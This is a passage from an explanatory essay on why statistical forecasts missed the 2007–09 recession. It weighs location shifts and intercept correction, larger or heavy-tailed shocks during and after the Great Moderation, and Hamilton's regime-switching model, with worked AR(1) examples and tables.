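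However, the errors average zero only over many possible histories. In a single recession, a rise in φ can also produce a run of errors in the same direction, because growth that falls below the mean now stays there longer. With φ at 0.8, the old model's successive errors have a correlation of about 0.6. A run of over-optimistic forecasts therefore fits a location shift well but does not prove that one happened.

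The mean and the dynamics may also move together. *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2023) points out that the mean of an AR(1) equals its constant divided by 1 − φ. If the constant in the example stayed at 0.49 while φ rose to 0.8, mean growth would increase from 0.7 to 2.45 percent a quarter, so the change in dynamics would have caused a location shift.

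### Why a wrong model need not fail

Suppose that growth also depends on last quarter's bank lending, zₜ₋₁, which has a mean of κ (kappa):

yₜ = μ + φ(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + β(zₜ₋₁ − κ) + εₜ

A forecaster who knows nothing about lending fits an ordinary AR(1). If lending is uncorrelated with past growth, the forecast error is β(zₜ₋₁ − κ) + εₜ. Lending is above its mean in some quarters and below it in others, so the error averages zero. The error is larger than it would be with the right model, but the forecaster estimated σ from residuals that were also larger, so the interval is wider and covers about the right share of outcomes.

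The same reasoning applies to a model with the wrong lags. A forecaster in the example economy who ignored φ and forecast 0.7 percent every quarter would have errors with a standard deviation of 0.524 instead of 0.5. An interval of ±1.03 points would still contain 95 percent of outcomes. Clements and Hendry use this argument to play down several popular explanations for forecast failure, including imprecise estimates and overfitting (fitting accidental features of the sample). These faults reduce accuracy but do not usually explain a sudden deterioration.

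Castle and colleagues allow some exceptions. A model without a constant gives biased forecasts of a series whose mean is not zero. If the residuals are positively correlated, the forecaster may underestimate the size of the errors and wrongly conclude that the forecasts failed.

If mean lending falls from κ to κ*, a univariate model's forecasts of growth are biased by β(κ* − κ), even though the relationship between lending and growth has not changed. A univariate model omits nearly all other variables, so a shift in the mean of any important one can make it fail.

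### What a shift in the mean does to an AR(1)

A location shift causes failure even when the model was exactly right before it. Let the mean change from μ to μ* and leave φ and the shocks alone. Growth in the new economy is

yₜ₊₁ = μ* + φ(yₜ − μ*) + εₜ₊₁

The forecaster knows the true φ and the true old mean, and forecasts μ + φ(yₜ − μ). Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives

error = (1 − φ)(μ* − μ) + εₜ₊₁

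The shock averages zero, so the bias is (1 − φ)(μ* − μ). It does not depend on how long ago the shift happened, because the forecaster still combines each new value yₜ with the old mean.

If mean growth in the example falls from 0.7 to −1.0 percent, the bias is 0.7 × (−1.7), or −1.19 points a quarter. In the earlier example of a recession, growth dropped to −1 percent at once, and the first error was −1.7 points. Here growth approaches its new mean over several quarters, because part of each quarter's growth carries over to the next. The table shows average values, starting from a quarter in which growth was normal.

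| Quarter after the shift | Growth | Forecast, moving origin | Error | Forecast, fixed origin | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.49 | 0.70 | −1.19 | 0.70 | −1.19 |
| 2 | −0.85 | 0.34 | −1.19 | 0.70 | −1.55 |
| 3 | −0.95 | 0.24 | −1.19 | 0.70 | −1.65 |
| 4 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.19 | 0.70 | −1.69 |

A bias of −1.19 is 2.4 standard deviations of the shocks. An outcome falls inside the one-quarter interval only if a favourable shock offsets enough of the bias, so coverage drops from 95 to about 34 percent. The chance that four one-quarter errors in a row are negative rises from about 6 to about 97 percent.

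For growth summed over four quarters from a fixed origin, the biases add up to −6.08 points. The standard deviation of that forecast error is 1.29 points, so the average outcome is 4.7 standard deviations below the forecast. The 95 percent interval therefore covers only about 0.3 percent of outcomes, even though the shocks in this economy are no larger than before.

Econometricians call a model that returns to a long-run mean an equilibrium-correction model. In the example, the AR(1) forecasts that growth will close 70 percent of its distance from 0.7 percent in the next quarter, but growth is heading for a new mean of −1.0 percent. After the first bad quarter, the model therefore forecasts that growth will rise from −0.49 to 0.34 percent, but it falls to −0.85 percent. Hendry (2004), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models*, warns that after such a shift the forecasts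 tend to move in the opposite direction to the data.

Differencing protects an ARIMA model of GDP against a one-off drop in the level, but not against a lasting fall in average growth. Clements and Hendry say differencing explains much of the success of random walks and Box–Jenkins models against more elaborate models.

Clements and Hendry's main example is the British money supply, not a recession. They studied M1, which consists mostly of cash and current-account balances. A 1984 law allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, so people wanted to hold more M1. Clements and Hendry fitted a four-variable model to data up to mid-1985. The model omitted the new interest rate, and its one-quarter forecasts predicted that inflation-adjusted M1 would fall while it was rising faster than ever recorded. Almost all the outcomes over the next four years were outside the 95 percent intervals.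 The same model in differences had almost no bias. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the cause is known and the change was permanent, but a recession may be a different sort of event.

Clements and Hendry also distinguish a location shift, after which the errors cluster on one side, from a single very large shock, after which the next shock is as likely to be positive as negative, even if volatility has risen. Shi's six one-quarter-ahead errors for US GDP from 2008Q1 to 2009Q2 are too few to distinguish a shift in the mean from larger shocks. They average −118 billion dollars, or 2.1 of the model's standard deviations, which is near the bias in the example. But two are slightly positive, one is −308 billion, and their spread around the average is more than double what the model allows. Castle and colleagues expect some unevenness, since real shifts usually take time to complete.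 A model in logarithms allows for larger shocks, and by its standard the average error is only about 1.3 standard deviations and the spread is unremarkable.

### Correcting the forecasts after a shift

Re-estimating the model as new data arrive changes the estimated mean only slowly when it is based on decades of data. After 100 quarters with average growth of 0.7 percent, the four bad quarters in the table lower the sample mean only to 0.64 percent.

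Re-estimation can also help by raising the estimate of φ. Castle, Doornik and Hendry fitted an AR(1) to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020, which included the Covid lockdowns, and forecast the following 18 months. The model fitted the lockdown period very badly but forecast well. When they added terms for three one-off outliers and four step changes in the mean, the fit became excellent but the forecasts became much worse. They argue that an unmodelled shift pushes the estimate of φ towards 1, and that a model with φ equal to 1 is a random walk, which has no old mean to return to. The step changes removed that protection, and they also described the lockdowns wrongly if the dynamics had changed.

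Intercept correction removes the old mean directly. The forecaster adds the latest error to the next forecast:

plain forecast = μ + φ(yₜ − μ)

latest error = yₜ − μ − φ(yₜ₋₁ − μ)

corrected forecast = yₜ + φ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

The mean cancels, and Castle and colleagues show that differencing the model after estimation gives exactly the same forecast. The forecaster estimates φ as usual, then uses it to predict the change in growth from the previous change.

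Write b for the bias of the plain model. If the shift has already affected both the latest error and the next one, the error of the corrected forecast is

(b + εₜ₊₁) − (b + εₜ) = εₜ₊₁ − εₜ

The bias is gone, but the error now contains two independent shocks, so its variance is 2σ² instead of σ². *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2008) also gives a doubled variance as the drawback of both methods.

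Castle and colleagues smooth the correction by replacing the fixed mean with averages over recent quarters. When all the averages cover k quarters, this amounts to adding the mean of the last k errors to an AR(1) forecast. The forecast error variance is then only σ²(1 + 1/k), but the bias takes k quarters to disappear. As k grows to cover the whole sample, the forecasts approach those of the original model.

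A random walk for growth is even simpler, with no parameters to estimate. Its forecast is last quarter's growth, which already reflects the new mean and anything else that has changed, whether or not the forecaster understands it. The average errors for the fall in mean growth from 0.7 to −1.0 are as follows.

| Method | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 | Standard deviation |
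|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AR(1) | −1.19 | −1.19 | −1.19 | −1.19 | −1.19 | 0.50 |
| Intercept correction | −1.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Correction over 2 quarters | −1.19 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Correction over 4 quarters | −1.19 | −0.89 | −0.60 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Random walk for growth | −1.19 | −0.36 | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.62 |

The first column is the same throughout, because no method that relies on past growth can react to a shift before it appears in the data. Clements and Hendry acknowledge this and claim only to prevent the run of errors that follows. Intercept correction raises coverage in the first quarter from 34 to about 61 percent without improving the forecast, because it widens the correct 95 percent interval from ±0.98 to ±1.39 points.

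From the second quarter on, intercept correction reduces the root mean squared forecast error from 1.29 to 0.71 points. If there has been no shift, it raises the error from 0.50 to 0.71. Clements and Hendry compare this to insurance, with the extra noise as the premium. The mean squared error is b² + σ² without the correction and 2σ² with it, so a lasting correction reduces the error only if the bias b is larger than σ. In the example, this requires mean growth to shift by more than 0.71 points a quarter.

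In normal times, the random walk's extra error is larger at longer horizons. When forecasting growth over four quarters, its errors have a standard deviation of 2.27 points, against 1.29 for the AR(1). Clements and Hendry cite a comparison by Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen using the model of Norway's central bank. Over a single 12-quarter horizon, the bank's model did best and a twice-differenced forecast did worst. When the researchers split the same period into three and forecast each part afresh, the twice-differenced forecast did best. Restarting more often gives the forecaster more chances to begin after a shift and leaves less time for noise to accumulate.

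The usual formula for forecast intervals assumes that one-step errors are independent, but successive errors of an intercept-corrected AR(1) have a correlation of −0.5, because each shock enters two of them with opposite signs. Clements and Hendry warn that the formula can also be badly wrong for forecasts from a differenced model. Forecasters can also get the interval wrong by fitting one mean to a sample that contains an old shift, because they then treat the shift as ordinary variation. *Seeing into the Future* gives an example in which the resulting interval is wider than the range of all previous observations.

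### Forecasting a shift in advance

Avoiding the first miss would require a forecast of the shift itself. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six conditions, all of them necessary:

1. The shift is predictable, which means that its causes are already at work.
2. Information relevant to predicting it exists.
3. The forecaster has that information at the forecast origin.
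4. The forecasting model uses it.
5. There is a workable method for choosing the right model.
6. The resulting forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, and the forecaster can measure their uncertainty.

They separate the ordinary influences on an economy from "break drivers" such as new laws, wars and financial innovations. A model can describe the ordinary influences well but omit the break drivers. A univariate model uses only the series' own past, so it can meet the fourth condition only if that past contains a warning.

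Castle, Fawcett and Hendry think the financial crisis of 2007–09 met some of the conditions. Risky mortgages, high leverage and growing unsecured credit were among its causes, and some of the relevant data may have been available in time. Other information, such as the scale of lending that banks kept off their balance sheets, emerged only later. The crisis also depended on policy decisions that a forecaster may have had no way to predict, such as letting Lehman Brothers go bankrupt when Bear Stearns, another investment bank, had merged with JPMorgan. A credible warning might also lead governments to prevent the crisis, which would make the forecast look wrong. The three economists admit that they have no clear example of anyone forecasting an economic break with their approach.

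A forecaster who can't predict when a shift will start might still predict how it will develop. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, treat successive growing forecast errors of the same sign as evidence that a trend has changed. They first correct for the errors one by one and then replace the corrections with a fitted path. But in their review, Castle and colleagues conclude that modelling a location shift in progress is not much better than a robust method such as intercept correction. The forecaster has to assume a shape for the shift and estimate it from very few observations.

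The earliest observation is particularly hard to interpret because a location shift and a measurement error look identical in a single data point. The forecaster should carry a real shift forward but ignore an error that the statistical agency will later revise away. Castle and colleagues say that more frequent data and the pattern of revisions can help to distinguish the two after a few periods.

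### When the shift is temporary

A serious difficulty for this view is that recessions end. If mean growth falls only for a while, a correction that works during the recession will make the forecasts too pessimistic when the recovery starts. Castle and colleagues accept that intercept corrections can make forecasts worse when an economy switches between states, because the process then already includes a return to normal.

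Suppose that mean growth in the example falls to −1.0 percent for four quarters and then returns to 0.7. The plain AR(1) has a bias of −1.19 in each of the four quarters and none in the fifth. The intercept-corrected forecast has a bias of −1.19 in the first quarter and +1.19 in the fifth, because the forecaster adds the recession's last error to a model that is correct again. The expected squared errors over the five quarters sum to 6.9 for the plain model and 5.3 for the corrected one, so the correction is still worthwhile despite the overshoot.

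The correction does not help in shorter recessions. Over a two-quarter recession and the first quarter of recovery, it raises the total error from 3.6 to 4.3. Smoothing the correction makes the overshoot last longer. If it is averaged over four quarters and the recession lasts four quarters, the forecasts are too low for the whole first year of recovery, and the total error over the two years is slightly higher than with no correction.

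Leaving the correction on in normal times also increases error, adding 0.25 to the expected squared error in every calm quarter. In a six-quarter recession, about the length of the one that began in December 2007, the correction reduces the total expected squared error by 3.9, and 16 calm quarters are enough to cancel that reduction. The American expansion before that recession lasted six years, or 24 quarters. On these numbers, always correcting adds more error in expansions than it removes in recessions. The case for correction therefore depends on knowing roughly when to start, and Castle and colleagues note that forecasters do not know the timing or duration of shifts in advance.

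Clements and Hendry reply that many shifts seem to be highly persistent, because systematic forecast failure would be less common if most shifts were brief or were only errors in the data. This answers part of the objection, since a correction can improve forecasts in a recession of three or four quarters even if the shift is not permanent. Their reply has little bearing on the recovery. They may also overestimate how long shifts usually last, because a brief shift is less likely to produce a run of errors that anyone would count as a failure.

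These authors use "shift" for changes that later reverse. Castle and colleagues' chart of British growth since the 1950s marks shifts around the oil-crisis slump of the 1970s, the boom and crash of the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the recession of 2008. In Shi's American data, growth returned to near its old average in 2009Q3, so the shift in mean growth lasted about six quarters.

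## The view that the shocks were larger than the calm years suggested

In the growth example, a location shift lowers the coverage of a 95 percent interval to 34 percent even though the shocks stay the same size. Other economists assume instead that the shocks grow while the averages and dynamics stay fixed. Mean growth is still 0.7 percent a quarter and φ is still 0.3, but σ, the typical size of a shock, rises above the 0.5 points that the forecaster estimated from earlier data. The point forecasts are then as good as any based on past growth can be, but the interval is too narrow.

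If σ doubles to 1 point, an interval of ±0.98 points extends slightly less than one standard deviation either side of the forecast, and its coverage falls to 67 percent. If σ triples, coverage falls to 49 percent. These coverage rates are the same at every horizon, because the standard deviation of every forecast error is proportional to σ. The chance of a deep recession changes much more, proportionally. Doubling σ raises the chance that output falls by 4 percent or more over a year from one in 15 million to one in 240.

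### The Great Moderation and the choice of sample

An estimate of σ depends on the years used, and an American forecaster in 2007 could choose between very different periods. Stock and Watson's *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?* describes the long expansion of the 1990s and the mild recession of 2001 as part of a two-decade trend towards steadier growth. Economists call this period the Great Moderation. Stock and Watson's *Disentangling the Channels of the 2007–09 Recession* (2012) gives standard deviations of four-quarter growth before, during and after the Great Moderation, in percentage points and measured around slow-moving trends.

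| Series | 1959–83 | 1984–2004 | 2005–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Consumption | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Investment | 11.4 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Industrial production | 5.2 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| Nonfarm employment | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

Clark (2009), in *Is the Great Moderation Over?*, lists structural change, better monetary policy and luck as possible causes of the calm, and recalls that many economists expected it to last. The cause matters to a forecaster because, if the calm was due to luck, large shocks could return at any time.

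If the volatility of forecast errors is proportional to the volatility of GDP growth in the table, a 95 percent interval based on 1984–2004 would cover 77 percent of outcomes in an economy as volatile as that of 1959–83. In the growth example, σ would rise from 0.5 to 0.81 points, and a 4 percent fall in output over a year would still have a probability of only one in 1,700. A return to the old volatility would therefore often put outcomes outside the interval, but a recession like that of 2008 would remain unlikely without shocks that were large even by the standards of the 1970s.

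Using a longer sample can also make the interval wrong in both calm and volatile years. If half the sample comes from the calm period and half from the volatile one, the estimate of σ is about 0.67. The resulting 95 percent interval covers 99 percent of outcomes in calm years and 90 percent in volatile ones.

Ng and Tambalotti (2012), in *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, measured how much the choice of sample affected the apparent odds of the recession. They estimated a standard model of the kind central banks use on data from 1984Q4 to 2007Q4, and used it to forecast growth, inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate for 2008 and 2009. They then repeated the forecast with the same parameters but measured the size of the shocks on data going back to 1954. According to MacroBusiness' *The Great Modulation* (2012), which reproduces much of their post,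 the median forecasts were similar but the longer sample gave wider bands.

The recession was "entirely off the radar" of the model with the calm-year shocks, but unlikely and far from impossible with the longer sample. Since the two versions differ only in σ, this is evidence that the calm years narrowed the bands, though not that a longer sample would have produced a better central forecast.

In the published discussion of Stock and Watson's 2012 paper, David Wilcox reported that two of his Federal Reserve colleagues had used the Fed's main model before the recession to estimate the chance of interest rates being stuck at zero for several years. They found it to be practically a statistical impossibility. Later work with more models and more sources of uncertainty gave a higher probability, but the event still appeared fairly unlikely.

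### A warning from house prices

In *Caught in the Housing Crash*, Löffler (2008) blames the users of the models rather than the models, and asks what a bank's risk manager could have learned about US house prices from an AR(1) model and data up to June 2005, before prices peaked in 2006.

Löffler started with the Case/Shiller national index, which begins in 1987, and simulated 100,000 possible paths up to 2008Q3. Even the one-in-a-thousand worst case was little more than a levelling-off, with small declines after three years. Löffler then switched to an inflation-adjusted government index that begins in 1975. With that index, the one-in-a-hundred worst case for 2008Q3 was 2 percent below the actual level.

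The estimate of φ was 0.918 with the short sample and 0.527 with the long one. After a year, 71 percent of any above-average growth remains in the short-sample forecast, compared with 8 percent in the long-sample forecast. The short sample led the model to extrapolate the boom, so the choice of sample affected the centre of the forecast as well as the width of the band.

More elaborate models gave more severe scenarios. When Löffler let the variance of the shocks depend on recent shocks, the one-in-a-hundred case was 14 percent below the actual index. By contrast, the mortgage company Fannie Mae, which collapsed in 2008, tested itself against an immediate 5 percent fall in house prices followed by a return to the long-term path. Löffler estimates that after three years this scenario was milder than a worst case with a 3 percent probability, although the company wanted enough capital for a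 credit rating with a three-year default rate below 0.1 percent. He concludes that either risk managers misused their models or their bosses overruled them.

That verdict depends on the choice of index. The useful warning came from the index that fell less, with a largest quarterly fall up to 2008Q3 of 3.3 percent after inflation, compared with 6.9 percent for Case/Shiller. The model based on Case/Shiller gave no warning. Löffler prefers the longer series for reasons that a risk manager could have known in 2005. The Case/Shiller history was mostly one long boom, and a statistical test could not rule out that its price growth had no normal rate to return to.

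Löffler's test is also easier to pass than 95 percent coverage. Banks plan for events with a one in a hundred or one in a thousand chance, so a model can assign an outcome enough probability for banks to plan for it even if the outcome falls outside the model's 95 percent interval.

### Rare, very large shocks

*The Great Moderation Never Ended*, a 2017 Marginal Revolution post, argues that the 2008 recession only interrupted the calm, since growth afterward was much steadier than from the 1950s to the 1980s. The post concludes that luck cannot have caused the calm, which is too strong, because a second quiet spell could also be luck. But if the calm did return, an estimate of σ from the calm years was about right for most quarters, and the interval failed because it didn't allow for an occasional enormous shock.

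Statisticians describe such shocks with heavy-tailed distributions, which make extreme values more likely than the normal distribution does. A common choice is the Student t distribution, whose tails get heavier as its degrees-of-freedom parameter gets smaller. The table compares t-distributed shocks with larger normal shocks in the growth example. The forecaster's interval is ±0.98 points throughout, and 2.5 points is five times the original standard deviation.

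| Shocks | Coverage | One-quarter miss of over 2.5 points | Output falls 4 percent or more in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 0.5 | 95% | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 15 million |
| Normal, σ = 1.0 | 67% | 1 in 80 | 1 in 240 |
| Normal, σ = 1.5 | 49% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 25 |
| Student t with 4 degrees of freedom, σ = 0.5 | 95% | 1 in 470 | roughly 1 in 3,000 |

Replacing the normal distribution with the t distribution barely changes coverage, but it makes misses beyond five standard deviations about 3,700 times more likely. The variance stays the same because most shocks are smaller, with 77 percent falling within one standard deviation of zero, compared with 68 percent under the normal.

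A forecaster who checks only the coverage of past intervals will not notice heavy tails, and may not see them in the data either. Even when shocks are heavy-tailed, the chance that 23 years of quarterly data contain none beyond four standard deviations is about 64 percent, so the economy can easily look as calm for two decades as it did during the Great Moderation.

Cúrdia, Del Negro and Greenwald (2013), in *Rare Shocks, Great Recessions*, estimated how heavy the tails of the distributions of economic shocks are. They fitted a well-known model of the US economy with seven kinds of shock to seven quarterly series from 1964Q4 to 2011Q1, and estimated the degrees of freedom of each shock's distribution. Slow changes in volatility also produce clusters of large shocks, which can look like heavy tails, so they ran versions of the model with and without such changes.

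In the best-fitting version of the model, shocks to productivity, households' preference for spending now over later, the efficiency of investment, and wages had heavy tails, with fewer than six degrees of freedom. With six degrees of freedom, Cúrdia and colleagues would expect 0.17 shocks beyond five standard deviations in 200 quarters, compared with 0.0001 under a normal distribution. Shocks to government spending and to firms' price margins were close to normal. Monetary policy shocks looked extremely heavy-tailed until the model allowed for slow changes in volatility, because the large shocks were concentrated in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

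Data ending in 2004 also favoured heavy tails, so the main finding does not depend on hindsight about 2008. Heavy tails also make the drop in volatility during the Great Moderation look smaller. With normal shocks, output was 1.7 times as volatile in 1981 as in 1994, but with heavy tails the ratio was 1.3, because the model attributed part of the earlier turbulence to a few very large shocks.

Cúrdia and colleagues also recalculated history without the heavy-tailed part of the shocks and found that the 2007–09 recession would have been about as mild as that of 1990–91. This is limited evidence, because they shrank the large shocks without adding variance elsewhere, so any recession that contained large shocks was bound to become milder. They also point out that ordinary shocks could look heavy-tailed in a linear model if the economy amplified them, for instance when banks run short of capital.

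### Whether the economy responded as before

Larger shocks are a full explanation only if the economy reacted to them in its usual way. Stock and Watson tested this in their 2012 paper with 200 US series, quarterly from 1959Q1 to 2011Q2. The series cover output, employment, prices, interest rates, credit, housing and share prices. They used a dynamic factor model, in which a few common factors drive most of the movement in all the series:

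xᵢₜ = λᵢ₁F₁ₜ + λᵢ₂F₂ₜ + … + λᵢ₆F₆ₜ + eᵢₜ

Here xᵢₜ is the value of series i in quarter t, usually a growth rate, measured as a deviation from its slow-moving trend. F₁ to F₆ are the six factors. Each λ (lambda), or loading, is the effect of one factor on the series, and eᵢₜ is movement specific to that series. The factors follow a VAR.

Nobody observes the factors directly, so Stock and Watson calculated them as weighted combinations of 132 detailed series, using the weights that best summarise how the series move together. They left broad totals such as GDP out of this step and estimated all the weights and loadings from data up to 2007Q3.

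Stock and Watson then imagined a forecaster in 2007Q3 who had this model and knew the future values of the six factors, but nothing else about the future. If the recession had brought a new kind of disturbance, or if the economy had reacted differently to the old kinds, the predictions for the 200 series would have become less accurate. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared values of the series. A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and a negative R² means the prediction was worse than assuming the series would stay on trend.

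| Series | R², 1959–2007Q3 | R², 15 quarters from 2007Q4 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Total consumption | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Industrial production | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Nonfarm employment | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Housing starts | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Expected stock market volatility (VIX) | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.44 | −1.51 |
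| Monetary base, adjusted for inflation | 0.16 | −0.03 |

The old factors did about as well as ever for most series. The score for GDP was no lower than after the 2001 peak. Predicted growth over four quarters followed actual growth closely, so the misses were mostly quarter-to-quarter noise.

The model's largest failures have simple causes. The model is linear, so it predicted that the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates far below zero. Its data also contained no precedent for the money that the Fed created after 2008. Business loans shrank more than predicted and took longer to recover. The old factors did not fully explain the house price boom of 2004–06, and they slightly underpredicted the speed of the crash. The model also fitted earnings and productivity badly, which Stock and Watson attribute to timing and to a change dating from the mid-1980s.

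Formal tests led to much the same conclusion. At the 5 percent level, a test for a change in the loadings should reject stability for about 5 percent of series by chance. Stock and Watson rejected it for 12 percent when they compared the recession with 1984–2007, and for 15 percent when they compared it with the whole period since 1959. Most rejections were for materials prices, the duration of unemployment and measures of money, and none were for national accounts or industrial production series. Stock and Watson also looked for a missing seventh factor by checking whether the unexplained parts of the series moved together more than usual from 2007Q4, and found no sign of one.

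The size of the movements in the factors did change. For each series, Stock and Watson calculated the part of its factor-driven movement that could not be predicted from the previous quarter. In 2008Q4 these surprises were −10.3 standard deviations for oil prices, −8.3 for housing starts, +8.3 for the VIX and +7.7 for the TED spread, the gap between the rates on interbank loans and on Treasury bills. For GDP and consumption, no surprise in the recession reached three standard deviations.

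Stock and Watson conclude that the shocks were "simply larger versions of ones that had been seen before". They accept that the failure of Lehman Brothers and the bank rescues were new events, but argue that their effects on the economy were not. They also warn that 15 quarters may be too few for the tests to detect a change. The surprises for GDP may also be understated, because the VAR that produced them used data up to 2011 and so already reflected how output followed the financial shocks of 2008.

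### What the discussants objected

Several economists at the conference where Stock and Watson presented the paper thought it showed less than its conclusion suggested. Michael Kiley called it a tracking exercise, not a prediction exercise, because the imaginary forecaster sees the factors during the recession. Ricardo Reis compared it to being told total goods output and having to split it into durables and non-durables, which is easy as long as the usual relationship holds, whatever happens to the total. On this reading, which Stock said was essentially correct, the relationships among the series were stable, but the factors themselves could have become far more volatile. The R² of 0.64 for GDP therefore doesn't show that anyone could have forecast GDP.

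A shock in such a model is only an error term, and Alan Blinder thought an error of eight standard deviations was more likely to mean that something virtually unprecedented had happened than that an ordinary shock had been larger. Total US debt had risen from about 150 percent of GDP in the recession of the early 1980s to about 350 percent by the end of 2007, which could have changed how the economy responds to a given shock. Blinder nevertheless found the model's fit for the main series amazingly good. Ng and Wright (2013) find that recessions with financial origins behave differently from those due to supply problems or monetary policy.

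Christopher Sims checked the dynamics with a monthly VAR of six variables, fitted to data from 1971 to September 2007. Including an interbank interest rate noticeably improved his forecasts from September 2008, but they still underestimated the fall in output and employment. In the last three months of 2008 and the first half of 2009, many of the series had large errors that kept changing sign. Sims thought that the usual dynamics did not explain what was happening in those months, and that quarterly data partly hide this failure. Afterwards the errors returned to their normal size.

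Sims therefore calls it misleading to say that the crisis was just large shocks. But the errors also fit poorly with the view that the mean shifted, because a shifted mean would produce errors of mostly one sign. The errors were large in both directions for nine months and then subsided, which looks most like a temporary rise in volatility. Sims notes that the data before 2007 already contained outliers and long spells of high and low volatility, and he wants economists to model these directly, as stochastic volatility models do.

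The government's response may also have made the economy look more stable than it was. Sims compared the response to using an extinguisher on a kitchen fire. The temperature that evening may look normal, but only because someone put the fire out. Stock conceded that the results reflect only the combined effect of the financial shocks and the policies that countered them.

### Misses of one sign

Larger shocks explain wide misses but not a run of misses in the same direction. If shocks are independent and symmetric, the chance of four negative errors in a row is one in 16, regardless of how large σ is or how heavy the tails are.

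The hypothetical recession with four quarterly falls of 1 percent shows the difficulty. Its one-quarter-ahead forecast errors are −1.7 points and then −1.19 points three times. The chance of four shocks at least that bad is about one in 5 billion under the original model and one in 14,000 if σ doubles. With heavy-tailed shocks of the original variance, it is about one in 80 million, because several rare shocks would have to occur in a row. If mean growth has instead fallen to −1.0 percent, the chance of four quarters at least that bad is about one in 50.

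This comparison favours the location shift because the recession in the example is perfectly even, whereas the forecast errors Shi reports for US GDP were far from even. A run of negative errors is also not unusual. Independent shocks produce a run of four or more negative errors about three times in 100 quarters, and economists who study recessions select periods when output was falling, which are likely to include such runs.

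A better reply is that one shock can cause several misses. In the earlier example with bank lending, growth depends on last quarter's lending, but the forecaster looks only at growth. Suppose a single shock to lending takes 1.7 points off growth in the next quarter, and lending then closes 30 percent of the remaining gap each quarter. The univariate model's errors over the next four quarters average −1.7, −1.19, −0.83 and −0.58. A forecaster who also watched lending would have been surprised only once.

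Stock and Watson's results fit this account for the worst of the recession. In 2008Q4, when Shi's equation missed by 5.6 standard deviations, the enormous surprises they found were in financial markets, oil and housing, while those for GDP and consumption were positive. Their results fit the account less well for the slow decline beforehand. From 2007Q3 to 2008Q3, the surprises for both GDP and consumption were negative in all five quarters, even with the six factors in the model.

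William Brainard raised a related problem with the way Stock and Watson removed trends. Each trend is roughly an average over 30 quarters on either side, so it absorbs part of any long-lasting movement in one direction. Housing starts fell steeply from 2005 and stayed low, and much of that fall probably ended up in the trend. Trend GDP growth, estimated this way, declined from 3.7 percent a year in 1965 to 2.5 percent in 2005. Stock and Watson had therefore already removed slow changes in the mean when they found the economy to be stable. A slump of six quarters would barely affect such a trend, but the method cannot rule out a more lasting location shift. Stock agreed that the method may not always separate shocks from trends, especially near the end of the data.

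The shocks may also be lopsided. Cúrdia and colleagues assumed symmetric shocks but noticed that most of the large ones came in recessions. Bekaert, Engstrom and Ermolov (2024), in *Uncertainty and the Economy*, attribute the Great Moderation to milder supply shocks and milder ordinary demand shocks. They find that a third component, demand shocks with a long tail on the bad side, became more important. Such an economy is calm in most quarters, and its rare large surprises are mostly bad. This explains why the most extreme misses are forecasts that were too high. Several such misses in a row would also require the bad shocks to cluster in time or have effects that last several quarters.

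## The view that recessions are a separate regime and one series gives no warning

If bad surprises come in clusters, an economist can treat a cluster as a separate state of the economy, or regime, with its own average growth rate. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) contrasts this with the idea, implicit in linear models, that a recession is only a string of unusually bad shocks. Hamilton doubts that idea because growth in good years depends on the pace of innovation, and it is hard to say what a negative innovation would be. A recession may instead start when demand falls in many industries at once and rising unemployment then leads to more unemployment.

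Economists who take this view often also claim that past GDP does not show when a recession is about to start, so any warning has to come from other series. The two claims are independent, because a regime-switching model can use GDP alone and a linear model can use a dozen series.

### Hamilton's switching model

In the simplest version, growth in quarter t is

yₜ = m₁ + εₜ in an expansion

yₜ = m₂ + εₜ in a recession

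The shocks εₜ are normal with the same standard deviation σ in both regimes. The regime follows a Markov chain, so the chance of each regime next quarter depends only on the regime this quarter. An expansion continues with probability p₁₁ and a recession with probability p₂₂. Unlike a one-off location shift, a regime recurs, so we can use past recessions to estimate how fast output falls and how long the fall lasts.

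Hamilton gives two sets of values for annualized US growth. One comes from sorting quarters by the NBER's recession dates, and the other from maximum likelihood estimation on GDP from 1947 to 2004, without using those dates.

| | From NBER dates | From GDP alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in expansions, m₁ (%) | 4.5 | 4.62 |
| Average growth in recessions, m₂ (%) | −1.2 | −0.48 |
| Standard deviation of shocks, σ | 3.5 | 3.34 |
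| Chance that an expansion continues, p₁₁ | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Chance that a recession continues, p₂₂ | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The forecaster does not observe the regime and has to infer it from growth. Each quarter begins with a probability of recession, calculated from last quarter's probability and the chances of switching. When the growth figure arrives, Bayes's rule updates the odds, which are the probability of recession divided by the probability of expansion:

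new odds = old odds × exp{[(yₜ − m₁)² − (yₜ − m₂)²] / 2σ²}

The forecast for the next quarter is the average of m₁ and m₂, weighted by the probabilities of the two regimes.

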